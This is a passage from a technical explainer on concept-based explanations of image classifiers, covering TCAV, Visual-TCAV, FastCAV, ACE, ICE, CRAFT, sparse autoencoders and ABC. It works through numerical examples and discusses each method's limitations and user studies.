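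| 4 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.36 |

The sensitivity is positive for three of the four, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

Even a random set of images yields a vector, so a score on its own means little. Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test, so Kim and colleagues discarded it.

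A concept can pass the test even when its effect is small. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045, and the average lies more than four standard errors above 0.5. The result is significant, though the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the images. Every run also uses the same concept images, so the test cannot show whether those images were badly chosen.

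### What TCAV found

Some results for GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on ImageNet, match common sense, such as the relevance of "red" to fire engines and "striped" to zebras. Others point to bias, such as the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the network to recognise gender. With only 30 images per concept from a search engine, TCAV also ranked "arms" as the most important of the tested concepts for "dumbbell".

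Many of these results use relative vectors, which are trained against examples of rival concepts instead of random images. A vector for stripes trained against dots and meshes tests whether stripes, as opposed to other textures, raise the score. This test is narrower than one against random images, and its result can differ.

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. For the most severe grade, the concepts with high scores were the ones doctors use. For the mild grade, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade also scored high, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give that sign less weight. Oversight would need this kind of use, though the example rests on one expert's view of one network.

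To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim et al. wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong. A network that still recognises the photographs without captions must rely on the picture. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers roughly followed how well the networks recognised photographs without captions.

### Adding size and place

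The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. In the example above, the first photograph would count just as much with a sensitivity of 0.001 as with 1.00. So "grass" and "dimples" could have the same score for "golf ball" even if dimples contribute far more. The score also describes a whole class, so it cannot explain a particular error. It does not show where in an image the network detects the concept.

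*Visual-TCAV*, whose peer-reviewed version appeared in 2026, gives both the size of a concept's effect and the concept's location in the image. It computes the concept vector without a classifier, by subtracting the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. If two filters average (5, 6) on the concept images and (2, 2) on the random images, the difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to a length of 1. In a real layer, each filter has activations at many positions, and the method averages the difference over all of them. This leaves one number per filter and removes the influence of where the concept appeared in the example images.

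The concept map shows where in an image the network detects stripes. Like Grad-CAM, the method adds up the image's weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero, but it takes the weights from the concept vector instead of the gradients of a class, so the map doesn't depend on which class the network predicts. The method rescales the map to run from 0, a level typical of the random images, to 1, a level typical of the concept images.

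The method uses integrated gradients to calculate the size. An ordinary gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change, so it can be close to zero for an important feature if the class score has already levelled off. To calculate integrated gradients, the program starts with all the feature maps at zero and raises them in small steps to their actual values. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each activation by its average gradient. These contributions add up to the total change in the class score.

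*Visual-TCAV* keeps only the positive contributions and rescales them to add up to 1 for the class whose score rose most. It multiplies each contribution by the filter's weight in the concept vector, scaled so that the largest weight is 1, and by the value of the concept map at that position, then adds up the results. Suppose an image has two cells, and the concept map is 1 in the left cell and 0 in the right. The two filters contribute 0.3 and 0.2 in the left cell, and the other 0.5 comes from the right cell. The concept vector (0.6, 0.8) is scaled to (0.75, 1), so the attribution of "striped" is (0.75 × 0.3) + (1 × 0.2) = 0.425. Averaging this attribution over many zebra photographs gives a global explanation.

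The main validation resembles the caption experiment. It used photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with coloured squares containing a letter added as tags. Five networks were trained on sets in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images had the correct tag, and each was then tested on images with the wrong tag. A network that relies on tags will fail this test, so its accuracy gives an approximate ground truth for that reliance. As the share of tagged training images rose, accuracy on cucumbers fell, as did the attribution of "cucumber", while that of the taxi tag rose. TCAV gave sensible scores for the network trained without tags, but for the others it gave high scores to both objects and tags, even as accuracy collapsed. This is expected because TCAV's score is based on signs, so a concept that helps a little can look the same as one that helps a lot.

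The zebra tag had an attribution of almost zero in the network trained only on tagged images. That network classified any image without a taxi or cucumber tag as a zebra, so the low value is correct. But the method cannot attribute the prediction to the absence of those two tags, because it discards negative evidence. An analyst would learn that the zebra tag did not matter, but would have to work out from the other results why the network predicted zebra.

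In a second comparison, GPT-5 looked at explanations of 60 images from two of the networks and judged whether the object or the tag was the more important concept. It was right 98.33% of the time with *Visual-TCAV*, 71.67% with Grad-CAM and 65.83% with integrated gradients on pixels. The task favours *Visual-TCAV*, which gave GPT-5 a separate map and number for each concept, while the other methods gave it one heatmap. GPT-5's accuracy is also weak evidence of how well people would do.

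A third test, on standard networks, gradually removed the part of the activations along the concept vector. In ResNet50V2, removing the top-ranked concept for a class lowered the class score much more than removing the third-ranked one. This supports the ranking, but the test removes activations along the same vector that produced the attributions, so it cannot show whether the vector represents the concept it is named after.

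### Cheaper and steadier vectors

Significance testing requires computing many vectors for every concept and layer, which is slow in large networks. The layer before ResNet-50's own classifier has 100,352 activations, and the concept classifier must fit a weight for each. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the concept classifier with an average. It subtracts the mean activations of all the images, concept and random, from the mean activations of the concept images, and scales the result to a length of 1. When the two sets are the same size, this gives the same direction as the difference of means. In the example above, (5, 6) − (3.5, 4) = (1.5, 2), which again scales to (0.6, 0.8).

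They compared this with a linear support vector machine (SVM), the usual classifier for the task, using 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time. Accuracy is the share of new images that the vector correctly sorts into concept and random. Similarity is the cosine between vectors for the same concept trained with different random images, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These are the results for the layer before the classifier in four convolutional networks:

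| Network | Seconds per vector, SVM | Seconds per vector, FastCAV | Accuracy, SVM | Accuracy, FastCAV | Similarity, SVM | Similarity, FastCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 17.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 45.7 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| RegNetY | 312.4 | 6.1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.83 |

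Across all the networks tested, FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. It was also faster in a smaller rerun, but both methods took much less time there, so the absolute times depend on the set-up.

The similarity columns matter more for anyone who wants to interpret the vectors. In ResNet-50, two SVM vectors trained on the same concept images each sort new images with 98% accuracy, but they are nearly at right angles to each other. With 120 images and 100,352 dimensions, many boundaries separate the concept images from the random ones, and training produces only one of them. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) traces the variation to the choice of random images and to chance in the training of the classifier. High accuracy therefore shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that the analyst has found a unique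 direction that represents it.

FastCAV's vectors agree better between runs largely because the mean of the concept images stays the same and only the random images change. Any peculiarity of the concept images therefore affects every vector, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the vectors are correct. In TCAV, the two methods gave similar scores, and FastCAV's scores varied less between runs in most cases.

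The shortcut assumes that activations spread equally in all directions around their averages, which is rarely true. FastCAV and the SVM differed in accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of vectors, and the SVM was more accurate in about a third of those cases. On chest X-rays, FastCAV averaged only 0.72 accuracy and the SVM 0.71 across medical concepts such as pleural fluid. Explanations based on these medical vectors would call for more caution than explanations based on a vector for stripes.

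### How the choice of images changes the result

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, one using photographs from ADE20k and the other using photographs from Pascal. The vectors recognised their concepts well within each collection, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88 respectively. But the average cosine between the two vectors was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

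Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from differences between the collections. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images. The FastCAV results suggest that some of the disagreement may come from the classifier instead, since SVM vectors can differ almost as much when the concept images stay the same. Either way, two analysts who both test "rock" on the same network may be testing different things. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using images similar to those the network was trained on.

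They also question whether a network could plausibly use the chosen concepts. Using the features of an ImageNet network, they found that toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder to recognise than bathrooms. This makes it doubtful that a network first detects a bathtub and then uses it to classify the room as a bathroom. The argument is only suggestive, because a network could still combine several weak signs of a bathtub with other evidence.

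A vector can also pick up other concepts that appear in its example images, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. If many of the striped examples are also red, the vector may respond to both, and the TCAV score for "striped" will include the effect of red without showing that it does. When the team applied TCAV to a network that classifies skin lesions, entanglement made the results impossible to interpret, and changing the negative images substantially changed what a vector represented.

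A concept vector can also encode position. TCAV normally keeps a separate entry for every filter at every position, so examples with stripes on the left can produce a vector for "stripes on the left". *Visual-TCAV* avoids this by averaging over positions. Nicolson and colleagues use this effect by training separate vectors for the left and right sides to test whether a network treats a concept the same way in both places. They recommend mapping how vectors depend on position, computing vectors in several layers, and checking that related concepts have the expected similarities.

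A single vector may be too simple to represent a concept, even when the images are good. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) write in *GCPV* that the examples of a concept can occupy several separate regions of a layer's activations, and that one global vector hides both these sub-concepts and the outliers. They instead fit a vector to each labelled image and then group similar vectors. This can separate near from distant examples of the same object, and it helped them find out why a network confused buses with trucks. However, the method requires someone to outline the concept in every image.

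*Visual-TCAV* gives some evidence that the method tolerates small or imperfect sets of examples. Using 30 images instead of the full 120 for "striped" and 75 for "steeple" changed the attribution by less than 0.01 on average. Mixing 30 random images into 30 good ones also made little difference. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding random images moves the concept set's average straight towards the random average, which shortens the vector between the two but leaves its direction almost unchanged. Images that all share the same unwanted feature would turn the vector towards that feature.

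Sorting images by their similarity to a concept's vector can reveal such a feature. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector also represented the suits in the examples. When they sorted photographs of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women. An analyst can run this check on any concept before trusting its score. *Visual-TCAV*'s concept maps offer a similar check by showing whether the vector responds to the intended part of an image.

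These tests cannot detect a concept that nobody thought to test. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues warn in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* that choosing concepts by hand takes effort and expertise and invites confirmation bias. An analyst who suspects that a skin lesion classifier relies on colour will test colour and may well get a high score. If the network also relies on the coloured patches that appear next to benign lesions, that score will not show it. *Visual-TCAV* has the same limitation because its attributions overlap and do not add up to the whole prediction, so they cannot show how much remains unexplained. This is the main reason to extract concepts from the activations automatically instead of asking a user to supply them.

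## Discovering concepts by clustering and factorising activations

Automatic extraction needs only a trained network and a set of images of one class. A program takes pieces of the images, records the activations that each piece produces in one layer, and looks for recurring patterns. Each pattern is a candidate concept, illustrated by the pieces that show it most strongly. A person still has to look at the pieces and decide what they have in common.

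### Clustering image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced one of the earliest methods of this kind, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. For each class, they took 50 images and split each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of neighbouring, similar pixels. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, and small ones parts or textures. They then enlarged each segment to the network's input size, filled the space around it with grey, and recorded its activations in a late layer of Inception-v3.

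The K-means algorithm then sorted the segments into 25 clusters. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. Segments in the same cluster count as examples of the same concept.

Some segments fit their cluster poorly, so ACE keeps only the 40 nearest to each centre. It also drops clusters that are rare in the class. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and number more than 50, or if they number more than 100. Segments are presumably counted before each cluster is trimmed to 40. TCAV then ranks the remaining concepts by how often they raise the class score.

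Fifty images with 145 segments each give 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of up to 40 hold at most 1,000. ACE therefore discards at least 86% of the segments before it computes any importance scores. The share of image content lost is smaller, because the three divisions of each image cover the same pixels, but it is hard to say by how much.

Developers would want to know about some of the results. The most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of 50 training images they inspected. They also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class. For example, patches of zebra skin were enough for "zebra", without the outline of an animal.

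Thirty people tested whether the concepts were coherent by picking the odd one out of six images. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts from Broden. In a second test, participants described each concept in one word, and on average 56% of them gave the most common word or a synonym. People evidently found it easier to see that the segments belonged together than to agree on what they showed. Both tests used only concepts that remained after the clean-up, so they provide little evidence of how coherent the raw clusters were.

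ACE can also return near-duplicate concepts. For one class, it found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts with similarly high scores. It is unclear whether the network treats them differently or the clustering split them needlessly.

### Splitting activations into additive parts

K-means puts every segment in exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows both a wheel and a police logo. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows mixtures. Let A be a table with one row per image patch and one column per filter, so that each row holds the patch's activations. NMF looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to A:

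```
A ≈ W Hᵀ

minimise  ½ ‖A − W Hᵀ‖²   with no negative entries in W or H
```

Each column of H is a concept, written as one number per filter. Each row of W gives how much of each concept is in one patch. The double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of the product. A person or another procedure must choose the number of concepts.

Suppose a layer has three filters, and the two concepts are (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 3). Three patches might then factorise as follows:

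```
             A            W           Hᵀ
patch 1    2 5 3         2 1        1 2 0
patch 2    1 2 0    =    1 0    ×   0 1 3
patch 3    0 2 6         0 2
```

The first patch has activations (2, 5, 3), which equal 2 × (1, 2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3), or two parts of the first concept and one part of the second. If K-means had the same two vectors as its centres, it would assign the patch only to the first concept, because the squared distances to the centres are 19 and 20.

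Requiring entries to be non-negative suits activations that have passed through ReLU, since these are never negative. It also means that concepts can only add to one another, which tends to produce recognisable parts. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older way of factorising a table, allows negative entries. It may therefore describe a patch as a large amount of one pattern minus some of another, which is harder to illustrate with pictures.

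Finding the best factorisation is computationally hard, so programs usually alternate between the two tables, holding one fixed while solving for the other. This finds a good answer, but there may be others. If two patches have activations (1, 2) and (2, 1), the concepts could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), one for each filter, or the two patches' own activations. Both fit perfectly, so a good fit alone does not show that the network organises its activations in the way the concepts suggest.

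### Measuring what the concepts leave out

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced clustering with factorisation in ICE, which they describe in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They wanted to know how much information ACE loses, and its discarded segments make that difficult to measure. ICE does not cut up the images. It uses the activations at each position of the last feature maps as a row of A, so an image contributes 49 rows of 2,048 numbers in ResNet-50. (Bianchi and colleagues describe ICE as segmenting images first, as ACE does, but this conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' own account.)

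The product WHᵀ has the same shape as A, so the program can feed these rebuilt activations to the rest of the network and compare the predictions with the original ones. The difference, A − WHᵀ, is the part of the activations that the concepts don't capture.

In networks such as ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the averaged last feature maps, which makes the accounting exact. A concept's importance is its vector multiplied by the class weights. Suppose the class weights for the three filters are (0.5, 0.1, 0.2) and an image has averaged activations of (5, 3.5, 3.5). The closest non-negative mixture of the two concepts above is again two parts of the first and one of the second, or (2, 5, 3), with a leftover of (3, −1.5, 0.5). The score then breaks down like this:

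| Source | Amount × importance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| First concept | 2 × 0.7 | 1.40 |
| Second concept | 1 × 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Leftover | | 1.45 |
| Class score | | 3.55 |

An explanation that listed only the two concepts would sound complete but would miss 41% of the score.

Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and clustering on ResNet-50. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. With 30 or more concepts per class, replacing the original activations with those rebuilt by NMF or PCA lowered accuracy by 2 to 5%.

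They also recruited 157 people and gave each of them the concepts from one method. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images matched it. These are the average shares of correct answers, where guessing would give 20%:

| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
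| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over clustering was statistically significant only for Inception-v3. The clustering baseline grouped positions in the feature maps, so this comparison did not directly test ACE, which clusters image segments. NMF's clearer advantage over clustering is that it preserves more of the prediction.

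Asking users whether they understand an explanation can be misleading. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet, participants who saw PCA's concepts and those who saw NMF's both reported 78% confidence, but the PCA group was right about half as often.

### Random crops and concepts within concepts

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) went back to cutting up images, but into random square crops instead of segments. Networks are often trained on cropped images, so a crop is a more natural input than a segment surrounded by grey. CRAFT uses the images that the network assigned to the class, whatever their true label, because it aims to explain how the network identifies the class, including its mistakes. It averages each feature map into one number per crop and then applies NMF.

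The averaging removes the concept's position within the crop. ICE skips this step, and Fel and colleagues object that it would therefore treat grass at the top and bottom of an image as different concepts. This seems overstated, because ICE puts all positions into one table, so two patches of grass with the same activations would get the same concept wherever they are.

CRAFT's first addition is recursion. By its last layers, a network represents images of the same class similarly, and properties that were separate in earlier layers may have merged. If a concept looks muddled, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which yields sub-concepts. In a test, 73 people tried to spot the one crop in five that did not belong. Sub-concepts raised accuracy from 61% to 67% for non-experts and from 70% to 75% for machine-learning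 experts, though the experts' gain was not statistically significant.

The second addition is a different measure of importance, the total Sobol index. The program multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score. After many repetitions, it calculates how much of the variation in the score involves each concept:

```
S_i = E[ Var(score | every multiplier except m_i) ] / Var(score)
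```

The numerator is the average variation that remains when all the other multipliers are held fixed. If the score is 3m₁ + m₂, the first concept has an index of 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the score is m₁ × m₂, so that each concept matters only when the other is present, both have an index of 0.57. The indices then add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Unlike TCAV's derivatives, this measure covers the full range from a concept's complete removal to its full presence, but it doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the score. A score of 3m₁ − m₂ gives the same indices of 0.9 and 0.1, although the second concept now lowers the score.

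Finally, CRAFT traces the amount of each concept back to the pixels, which yields a separate heatmap for every concept in an image. In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were "dirt", on the ground, and "ski pants", on the legs of the spacesuit. The error makes some sense because people who shovel snow often wear ski pants. But people chose these names by looking at the crops, and the network might have responded to a texture that ski pants and spacesuits share.

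### One problem with different rules

ACE, ICE and CRAFT look like separate inventions, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that all of them solve the same problem. Dictionary learning is the search for a small set of vectors, the dictionary, that can rebuild a large table of data. The methods differ in what they allow W and H to contain:

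```
minimise ‖A − W Hᵀ‖², where

K-means (ACE)          each row of W has one 1, and the rest are 0
PCA                    the concepts in H are at right angles to one another
NMF (ICE, CRAFT)       W and H have no negative entries
sparse autoencoder     a neural network computes W from A,
                       and each row of W has few non-zero entries
```

This makes the trade-offs easier to see. K-means gives the simplest descriptions, since every patch is one concept, but it cannot represent combinations. PCA rebuilds the activations most accurately, but it looks for what varies between images. If every picture of a dog shows the head, PCA may overlook the head because it hardly varies. Fel and colleagues measured these differences on ten ImageNet classes. Their results for ResNet-50 were:

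| Method | Rebuilding error | Share of zero amounts | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

The error is relative to the size of the activations. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method runs on different subsets of the images, so lower is better. NMF falls between the other two methods on all three measures. They recommend it as the best compromise, but its error is still more than half the size of the activations. ICE's small losses in accuracy suggest that much of what the concepts leave out may not affect which class the network predicts, but this has to be checked for each network and class.

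A good dictionary doesn't show which concepts affect the class score. Researchers need a second step to measure this, and they can adapt methods designed to measure the importance of pixels. Options include TCAV's derivatives and CRAFT's Sobol indices.

Scoring concepts for each image separately also reveals groups of images that the network classifies for similar reasons. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. In some of the others, the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, and the network classified only 40% of those images correctly. A reviewer could use such figures to decide which predictions to check. The scores also help explain errors, such as an orange that the network misclassified as a lemon because of its peel.

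### Sparse autoencoders

NMF usually extracts a few concepts per class, while a sparse autoencoder can extract thousands from all classes at once, often more than the layer has filters. It is based on superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have units by representing each concept as its own direction, with slight overlap between directions. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time.

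The autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of the large one. Its encoder turns an activation vector e into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of e:

```
z = σ( W_enc (e − b) + b_enc )
ê = W_dec z + b
```

Here σ is a function such as ReLU that produces zeros, and b and b_enc are learned offsets. The autoencoder is trained to make ê close to e while using few non-zero entries in z. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction, so W_dec corresponds to H and z corresponds to a row of W.

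Sparse autoencoders became popular through work on language models, and most studies of images apply them to vision transformers. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) instead trained one on activations from the last stage of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, after training the network to recognise types of aircraft. Several features matched recognisable structures of the aircraft, but others mixed unrelated meanings, and the features could be located only coarsely in the image.

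Autoencoders can rebuild activations accurately without finding interpretable features. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections. All 27 combinations rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89 to 99% of their variation. To test whether the features were interpretable, the researchers had a captioning model describe each square of a 4×4 grid laid over the images. A language model read the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated a feature, guessed the concept, and used that guess to predict the activations on ten other images. The average correlation between predicted and true activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

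Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the shortfall may come from the captions, which lose visual detail. In a small survey of two features, their score had a correlation of 0.62 with people's judgements, but the confidence interval was wide, from 0.13 to 0.87. The score also did not correlate strongly with any of the usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, so a developer who picks an autoencoder by one measure may get a poor result on another.

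In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features with attributes that people had labelled. They found that existing measures could not reliably distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random weights, which is a basic requirement for such a measure. Evaluation is difficult partly because an autoencoder may split one concept among several features. Suppose four of eight images show a striped belly. If one feature is active on two of those four and another feature on the other two, each finds half of the cases, but together they find them all. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a group of features.

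They then test the match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. A feature matched to stripes should switch on when the stripes appear. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on these pairs, probably because coincidental matches are more likely with more features. Medium-sized dictionaries gave the best balance between matching the labels and doing well on the pairs.

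The largest test with people is *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), which analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants. After seeing examples of a feature, participants clicked where they expected it to be active in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, they scored 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images, and between 71 and 80 for four general-purpose models of similar size, including CLIP. Participants were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but these features had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. The same mismatch between confidence and accuracy appeared with PCA. All six models were transformers, so the scores may not apply to convolutional networks.

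### Cropping where the feature maps respond

ABC (Activation-Based Concepts), the method of Bianchi and colleagues, again uses convolutional networks and NMF. It uses the network's feature maps to decide where to crop images. Bianchi and colleagues object that ACE segments images by colour and CRAFT crops them at random, so both can split a concept that the network treats as a whole, or supply patches of background that the network does not use.

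In "Extracting Concepts from the Filters of Convolutional Networks to Support Human Oversight", the ABC method takes 500 images of a class, records the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and discards any map that is zero everywhere. Many of the remaining maps respond to the same region, so ABC groups similar maps with an earlier method and averages each group, which leaves three to eight maps per image.

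ABC then segments each averaged map at three resolutions and marks the 5% of the map with the highest activations. From all the segments, it chooses one that covers much of the marked area and little else, and crops the smallest rectangle around it to make a patch. The 500 images yield between 1,500 and 4,000 patches. Because stretching a tall or wide patch into a square could make it look like something else, ABC runs the patches through a version of the network that accepts any size. ABC then averages each feature map into one number and applies NMF to the resulting table.

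The next problem is how many concepts to extract. Extracting too few may miss important ones, while extracting too many makes them noisy, and adding one can change all the others because NMF recomputes the whole set. ICE and CRAFT leave the choice to the user. ABC tries every number from 7 to 20. For each concept, it computes the average cosine similarity between the activations of the 50 patches that contain the most of that concept. It keeps the number of concepts for which this similarity, averaged over the whole set, is highest. This criterion doesn't measure completeness, so a coherent set can still leave much of the activations unexplained.

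ABC then discards a concept if the similarity of its patches is below 0.5, and can merge two concepts if the cosine between their vectors is above 0.85. For "volcano" in VGG-16, these rules removed one concept whose patches had no obvious theme and merged two that both showed clouds and smoke. Each class ended up with 4 to 12 concepts and took 20 to 30 minutes to process.

ABC replaces NMF's vectors with new ones for the final explanation. It treats each concept's 50 patches as if a user had supplied them, and Visual-TCAV computes a vector from these patches and 500 random images. Discovered concepts can therefore be compared directly with concepts that a user chose by hand. However, the new vectors do not multiply back into the activations, so ABC cannot calculate a leftover as directly as ICE does.

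### A matching game and a misread volcano

Bianchi and colleagues compared ABC with CRAFT in a game of 40 questions, 20 for each method, in random order. Each question showed an example image and three groups of five images, and the player had to choose the group that represented the same concept as the example. A correct choice earned one point. Players could also choose two groups, which earned half a point if one was correct. Of the 217 players, one was excluded for scoring worse than random guessing. The other 216 averaged 94.9% on ABC's concepts and 69.3% on CRAFT's. Expertise in machine learning made almost no difference. The 142 players who had it scored 95.3% on ABC and 69.4% on CRAFT, and the rest scored 94.1% and 69.3%.

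The gap is large, but the game cannot show that better crops caused it. CRAFT extracted its default of ten concepts per class, and some overlapped, so a player could face two groups that both seemed right. ABC had already removed noisy concepts and merged similar ones. Bianchi and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the gap, alongside the confusing patches that random cropping produces. Cleaning up CRAFT's concepts in the same way before the game would have separated the two effects. The game also tests whether people can recognise a concept as a consistent group, which they could do without knowing how the network uses it.

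A photograph of a volcano that VGG-16 classified as "traffic light" better illustrates a possible use. ABC had extracted concepts for "traffic light", and Visual-TCAV measured how much each contributed to this mistake. The most important concept consisted of patches showing traffic lights suspended from cables, and its map highlighted electricity cables in front of the volcano. The second most important showed cars on a road, and its map highlighted the bottom of the photograph. The cable concept also raised the score for "pole", the network's third choice.

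Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few volcanoes near cities, so the network came to associate roads and cables with traffic lights. This explanation is still a hypothesis. Editing the cables out of the photograph would be a simple test, and adding images of volcanoes near cities to the training data would be a more thorough one.

Bianchi and colleagues set ABC's thresholds of 0.5 and 0.85 by looking at examples, and they have no systematic way to choose thresholds for another network or dataset. The method needs feature maps, so it does not yet work on vision transformers. Its concepts are unnamed groups of patches, and a person who looked at them came up with the phrase "suspended by cables".

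### What discarding concepts can hide

Removing incoherent concepts makes an explanation easier to read, but the network may still use what was removed. Ghorbani and colleagues found that none of ACE's incoherent concepts ranked among the five most important for any of their 100 classes. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only the concepts that survived the clean-up. The ranking is also biased against incoherent concepts, because TCAV learns each concept's vector from its example images. If these have little in common, the vector will be close to random and will probably score poorly, even if the network relies on something in a few of the images.

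ABC's rule has the advantage of measuring coherence in the network's activations, so it does not remove a concept just because people find it odd. But it compares whole patches. Suppose two patches have activations (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4). Both have a component of 3 along the concept (1, 0, 0), but their cosine similarity is only 0.36. If most of a concept's patches were like this, ABC would discard it as noise, even though the concept is equally strong in all of them and only the rest of the activation varies.

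These methods can also miss rare concepts. If a coloured patch next to benign skin lesions appeared in 10 of ACE's 50 images, ACE would discard its cluster unless it contained more than 100 segments, because the patch would appear in less than a quarter of the images. ABC uses 500 images per class but also assumes that very infrequent concepts are unlikely to matter. Even if that is true for the class as a whole, the patch may matter for the few patients whose photographs contain it. NMF describes activations only as sums of things that are present, so it cannot directly represent the units Hesse and colleagues found that respond to the absence of a concept.

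A safer design would hide noisy concepts from the main explanation but still report how much they contribute to the score. ICE's accounting allows this when the score is a weighted sum of the last layer. In the earlier example, dropping the second concept as incoherent would raise the unexplained part from 1.45 to 2.15 of the 3.55 points. An overseer who saw that 61% of the score was unexplained would have reason to look more closely at the image, but would not learn this from a list showing only the remaining concept.

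## Grouping feature maps layer by layer and asking people to name them

ABC leaves its concepts unnamed and takes them all from one layer. Two years earlier, Bianchi and colleagues had built a method that collects names from many people and covers nine layers. Its output, called an Interpretable Network Visualization (INV), explains one prediction with one column per layer. Each column contains a few heatmaps of the image, each with a percentage for its importance and three words describing what it highlights. For a photograph that the network correctly classified as "church", the most important word was "steeple", and "cross" and "roof" also contributed.

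Bianchi and colleagues took a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on ten ImageNet classes, including church, parachute, golf ball and tench (a freshwater fish). They explained 50 of its predictions, five per class.

### From hundreds of feature maps to a few

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 feature maps of the church, too many for anyone to inspect. The method weights each map as Grad-CAM does, by the average gradient of the class score, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1 in each layer. It discards maps with a weight of zero or less, and then those below 0.175%. This cut-off is slightly lower than the 0.195% each map would have if all 512 were weighted equally.

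The next step groups the remaining maps by the region they highlight. The program rescales the values in every map to run from 0 to 1, so that the grouping depends on where a map responds, not how strongly. After compressing the maps to fewer dimensions, it puts each in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. It keeps between three and eight groups, choosing the number that gives the clearest separation between groups.

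Grouping by region can mix different concepts. If one filter responds to the texture of stone and another to vertical edges, both may highlight the steeple and end up in the same group. The cat's nose example has the same problem, and the method relies on the words people provide to solve it.

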